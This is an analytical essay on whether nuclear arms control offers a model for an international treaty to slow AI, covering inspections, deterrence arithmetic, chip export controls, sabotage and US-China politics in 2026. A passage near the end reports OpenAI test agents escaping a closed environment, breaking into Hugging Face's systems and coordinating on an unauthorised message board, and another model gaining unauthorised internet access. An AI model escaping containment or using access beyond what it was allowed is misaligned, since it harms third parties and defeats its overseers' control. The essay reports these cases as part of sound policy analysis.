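Many of these preparations require governments to show rivals things they would rather keep private, as the plans of 1946 did. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for such disclosure is the main obstacle to arms control. If no form of inspection can prove compliance without helping a rival to attack, two governments may fail to agree even though both would be better off with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

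In 1963, for example, talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over how many inspections to allow. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions from abroad, but analysts could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered President Kennedy two or three visits a year. American negotiators, who had once asked for about twenty, came down to seven, but neither side would move further. Khrushchev suspected that the inspections were a cover for spying, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with so few visits.

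The difference between three and seven visits a year could have mattered. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 37 per cent chance of visiting at least one test with three visits and a 68 per cent chance with seven. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be about 4 and 10 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites. More visits would have made repeated cheating much riskier. They would also have given foreigners more chances to look around the Soviet Union.

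In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a narrower treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side thought it could detect violations without entering the other's territory. Underground testing remained legal and continued for decades. An AI treaty might similarly begin with the largest training runs, which are easiest to detect, but any activity it left out could also continue for a long time.

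In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They argue that inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that this access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. They find that agreements are least likely when both conditions hold.

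AI chips appear to have both problems, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and companies, laboratories and armies all use them. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where governments would find inspections hardest to accept.

Some disclosures may be easier to accept than they first appear. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Model weights and training methods are more sensitive, because a rival could use them directly. Confidential computing might help. A secure part of the chip runs a test that both sides have approved and releases only the result, so an inspector might learn that a model had passed without seeing its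 weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. Existing versions probably could not withstand an attack by a hostile state.

Even if the technology improves, it will help mainly at declared data centres, where the owner cooperates. To look for an undeclared one, inspectors may have to enter a building that the host government says has nothing to do with AI, and sometimes that will be true. The number of such visits, and who chooses the sites, could become as contentious as the choice between seven and three inspections was in 1963.

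## Does the nuclear record support or undermine a treaty to slow AI?

Good inspections would make a treaty to slow AI possible, but governments would still have to want one. Sceptics think they won't, because a country could gain more by cheating on AI than it could by secretly building a bomb, and because the treaty would demand more of the strongest countries than nuclear treaties did. Most of these differences are real. How much they matter depends on how strict the treaty is and how much its members fear the technology.

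### What the strongest countries would give up

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their bombs. Sceptics describe it as a cartel, in which countries that already had the weapon stopped others from getting it. A treaty to slow AI would have to restrain the United States and China first, so the NPT is poor evidence that such a treaty would work.

Defenders of a treaty answer that great powers share an interest in survival. A government that expects uncontrolled AI to kill its own people gains from a ban even if it leads in AI. A government that hopes to cheat would still prefer everyone else to comply, so it has a reason to support inspections in other countries.

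The best precedents for a treaty to slow AI are those between the United States and the Soviet Union, though the two countries accepted only limits that left each able to destroy the other. Panda cites the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of missiles, as an example of extremely intrusive verification. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither was in much danger if the other cheated. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

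The argument from survival also persuades only leaders who believe the danger is real. At a summit in November 2026, President Trump called AI "almost completely good", though he said it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Why "none" is harder than "few"

Nine nuclear states may be a tolerable result, but If Anyone Builds It argues that a single superintelligence built in secret would be fatal. If so, a treaty would have to prevent every violation, which is much harder than keeping violations rare. Suppose five governments could train a forbidden model, and each has a 1 per cent chance in any year of succeeding before anyone stops it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 14 per cent over three years, 40 per cent over ten and 78 per cent over thirty.

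These numbers are invented, but they show why many defenders ask only for delay. A treaty that will probably fail within thirty years may still be likely to last three. Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time well, for example to learn how to control more capable systems or to build the monitoring equipment that a longer treaty would need. Otherwise, the same danger returns later, perhaps with better algorithms and more chips in circulation.

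### When cheating pays

A simple formula shows what deterrence requires. A government that cares only about costs and benefits will cheat if

(1 − p)G > pL

where p is the chance that others catch it in time to stop it, G is what it gains if they don't, and L is what it loses if they do. If the penalty L is 1, cheating pays once the gain exceeds p ÷ (1 − p):

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Gain above which cheating pays |
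|---|---|
| 50% | 1 times the penalty |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 95% | 19 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

Better detection therefore helps most when detection is already good. Raising the chance of detecting cheating from 80 to 95 per cent lets a treaty deter it even when the temptation to cheat is nearly five times as great.

The words "in time" matter because early detection alone does not make p high. Inspectors caught North Korea 14 years before its first test, but nobody stopped it. The penalty is also uncertain, because it depends on what other governments are willing to do. Taiwan stood to lose American protection, while the isolated regimes in Nicholas Miller's study of sanctions had little left to lose.

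A stricter ban can make cheating more tempting. Hiding 100 warheads changes little if two countries may each keep 1,000, but under a total ban those 100 could be the only ones in the world. Similarly, if a ban closed today's largest data centres or limited them to small training runs, a hidden cluster that looks small beside them now could produce the most capable model anywhere.

But a strict ban can also make cheating easier to recognise. Inspectors under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, for example, would not have had to ask what a national enrichment plant was for. A ban on all large training runs would likewise remove some excuses. Whether strictness helps overall depends on which effect is larger. If a ban doubled the gain from cheating from 4 to 8 times the penalty, the chance of catching a cheat in time would have to rise from 80 to 89 per cent to keep deterrence where it was.

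So far the gain has been positive. That assumes the cheat can control what it builds. Let q be the chance that it can't, B the benefit if it can and H the harm it suffers if it can't. Then

G = (1 − q)B − qH

Suppose the benefit is 10 times the penalty for cheating and the harm is 100 times the penalty:

| Government's estimate of the chance of losing control | Gain from cheating | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
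|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 8% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10% | −1 | None |

If the risk were above about 9 per cent, the government would not build the system even if it were certain to get away with it. This is the best reason to think an AI treaty could be easier to keep than the NPT, because a secret bomb threatened other countries much more than the country that built it.

One weakness of the argument is that a treaty depends on whichever member with the means to cheat is least worried about AI. If nine governments put the chance of losing control of AI at 20 per cent and a tenth puts it at 1 per cent, the tenth government is the most likely to cheat.

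The other is that the calculation compares building the system with nobody building it. A government that thinks a rival will build one anyway expects to suffer the harm whether or not it cheats, so the danger gives it much less reason to hold back. Allied scientists reasoned this way about a German bomb in 1940. Fear therefore restrains governments only while each believes the others are holding back too, so they would need inspections even if all of them were afraid.

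### Money and private companies

AI Frontiers argues against the nuclear comparison on commercial grounds. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons, while AI has uses in nearly every industry. The sums at stake in AI are also large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest flotation in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

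Some of that value would disappear if the model were illegal, because a government that openly sold access to it would reveal that it had one. The government could still use the model for weapons, spying or scientific research and pass off the results as human work, so a secret model would keep much of its strategic value but lose most of its commercial value. The prospect of profit is probably more likely to stop governments from signing a treaty than to make them break one in secret. Companies and investors who expect to profit from AI can lobby against any limit, and nuclear weapons never had so many private backers.

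Private companies also make most of the important decisions about AI. An article in War on the Rocks points out that voters elect the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. It adds that armed forces guard nuclear weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their products quickly and widely.

This makes careless releases more likely, but it doesn't show that a treaty is unworkable. Companies are subject to national law, and commercial developers are easier to watch than a secret military laboratory because they raise money in public, recruit openly and sell what they make. The greater danger is that a government would quietly excuse its own companies, or take over a project and classify it. The United States kept quiet about Israel's bomb for political reasons, and a government might have stronger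 reasons to protect a company at home.

### Where to draw the line

AI Frontiers also argues that a country's position changes once it has even one crude nuclear bomb, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves. This leaves no obvious line between permitted and forbidden systems. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might create such a line, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

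Negotiators can set a limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins, as the IAEA did with its figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one weapon. But vague terms cause disputes, as the word "introduce" did between Israel and the United States.

A limit on AI training also goes out of date. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10<sup>24</sup>-operation model with about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>. After a little more than four years, 10<sup>22</sup> operations would be enough, and the draft does not require developers to report runs below that level. Uranium did not become easier to turn into a bomb nearly so fast, but the AI limit would have to fall every year to stay equally strict in practice.

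### How long chips can be controlled

The most important disagreement about materials is whether control of chips can support an AI treaty as control of fissile material supported the NPT. AI Frontiers says it can't. It describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually make comparable ones.

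Defenders of chip controls point to the supply chain, which depends on very few companies. Both sides may be right about different periods. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give the countries imposing them some time before competitors catch up. A five-year treaty could rely on that time, but a permanent ban could not.

The way the United States uses chip controls may also make them stop working sooner. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is buying few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may import under licence, because it is trying to develop its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Once it catches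 up, the United States and its allies will not be able to stop Chinese training runs by refusing to sell chips. A treaty would then need Chinese manufacturers to report their production as well.

AI Frontiers adds that freely available models may soon be good enough for most business and military uses, so governments will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. It treats this as an argument against controls, because there would be no small group of suppliers to regulate. But a government that can get most of what it needs from legal models may also have less reason to risk a secret training run, unless it wants superintelligence.

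### Three kinds of treaty

A total ban, a limit on the pace of development and a duty to announce large training runs would tolerate very different amounts of cheating.

| | Total ban | Limit on pace | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members promise | To train nothing above a fixed limit | To advance only at an agreed speed | To tell the others before a large training run |
| What a cheat gains | Possibly the only advanced model, with a lead that can grow for as long as the ban lasts | The delays that it skips | Surprise |
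| How much secret cheating it can survive | None, if one model could cause a catastrophe | Some, if members notice before the lead becomes decisive | A great deal, since the runs are legal anyway |
| Main weakness | It needs the best detection | Skipped delays add up | It slows nobody down |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal limit on the pace of AI development in the United States. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal, he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

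If an international treaty adopted this rule, a country that secretly ignored a 90-day wait would gain at most 90 days on the first generation of models, but could be almost a year ahead after four generations. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so four undetected violations might be enough for China to erase that lead or for the United States to double it. Inspectors would have several chances to notice, however, and the first violation would not ruin the treaty. But a wait is harder to verify than a large training run, because inspectors would have to know what a company was using its model for, not just that its chips were in use.

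A treaty requiring advance notice of training runs is the easiest kind to keep, and it could make the other two easier to negotiate. Members would learn what normal training looks like, and an unannounced run would give them a reason to ask questions. But if a single powerful model is enough to cause a disaster, knowing that a rival is about to train one would not prevent it.

AI Frontiers favours an even looser arrangement, modelled on the international bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. Such bodies work well when everybody wants to avoid the same accidents, but they would do little to stop a government that saw an advantage in secretly taking the risk.

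The nuclear record therefore most strongly supports limits that can survive a few failures. It offers much less support for a permanent, worldwide ban, because that would require better compliance than the NPT achieved. People who think the first superintelligence will probably kill everyone can accept this and still want a ban, since they think a looser treaty would also fail, though more slowly. To work, a ban would need either much better detection or governments that are as frightened of superintelligence as its supporters are.

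### Sabotage in place of a treaty

The threat of sabotage might restrain rivals without a treaty. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed in 2025. Governments might begin with spying and cyberattacks on a rival's training run, and bomb the data centre or its power supply if those failed.

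The threat of sabotage is attractive because it doesn't require any government to sign anything or admit inspectors. In the formula, it raises the chance that others stop a cheat in time. It might also support a treaty, because a member planning to break the rules would have to worry about sabotage as well as diplomatic complaints.

Comparing sabotage of a rival's AI project to nuclear deterrence is misleading. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation has to act only after an attack that everybody can see, but one that relies on sabotage has to act on intelligence that may be wrong, before its rival finishes training and can copy the weights. Sabotage is therefore closer to the Israeli attack on Osirak or the American invasion of Iraq than to the Cold War stand-off.

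Bombing nuclear sites has had mixed results, even against countries that could do little to retaliate. An American attack on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers, which makes the threat of such an attack less believable.

Another danger is that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worries about AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. He says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. Governments already prepared to sabotage each other would be even less likely to believe it was an accident.

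A treaty would reduce some of these risks because every government would know in advance which projects are forbidden. Without one, each government decides for itself when a rival's work has become intolerable, and the rival may not know where that limit is until it is attacked.

### What shocks can change

Defenders of a treaty also argue that weak rules can become stronger. India's 1974 nuclear test led suppliers to agree on common export guidelines in 1978, and the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol in 1997.

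These reforms took four and six years, which would be a long time in AI. The first shock might also do too much damage for anyone to learn from it. AI Frontiers attributes the strength of the nuclear rules to a unique worldwide consensus about the danger, which depended on the bomb's use in war.

Some smaller shocks have already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed computer environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. War on the Rocks reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they set up without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after another internal model got unauthorised access to the internet.

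Governments also reacted quickly, though without imposing any limits. Later in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, partly out of concern about runaway agents. This supports the claim that accidents make cooperation easier, but agreeing to discuss accidents is a much smaller step than adopting a rule to prevent them.

Panda advises specialists to prepare verification technology now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. That is sensible, because the political chance for an agreement might pass before engineers had the technology ready.

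### The politics at the end of 2026

By late 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published in September, argued for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he published a second part and announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, though safety work was exempt. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards required at each threshold.

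These companies have an obvious interest in rules that suit them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that large developers can afford large legal teams and would end up writing rules that shut out smaller competitors. That is a good reason to keep them from drafting the rules alone, but the delay also sets Anthropic back, since six weeks is roughly a quarter of a six-month lead. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, so one company's restraint did not slow its rivals. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

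The American government was unwilling to slow down. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Some members of Congress disagree. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban in November.

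China's foreign ministry says it is willing to continue talks with the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay, prominent Chinese experts rejected the call to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that development matters more than anything else, though he also favoured restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, which is close to what AI Frontiers recommends. These were experts'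 opinions rather than government policy, but they suggest that China might accept rules on particular dangers sooner than a limit on speed.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that month, they agreed to hold another in November.

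Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The agreement was not in any written statement from the meeting, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. It also would not slow AI development, and Bessent said competition would continue. The next formal round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News in Taiwan, but it is unclear what, if anything, it produced.

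Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." That seems right as long as the American president expects to win the race and influential Chinese advisers put development first. The superpowers negotiated the NPT to keep other countries from getting a weapon both already had, whereas in 2026 the United States and China would have to give up something each still hopes to get first.
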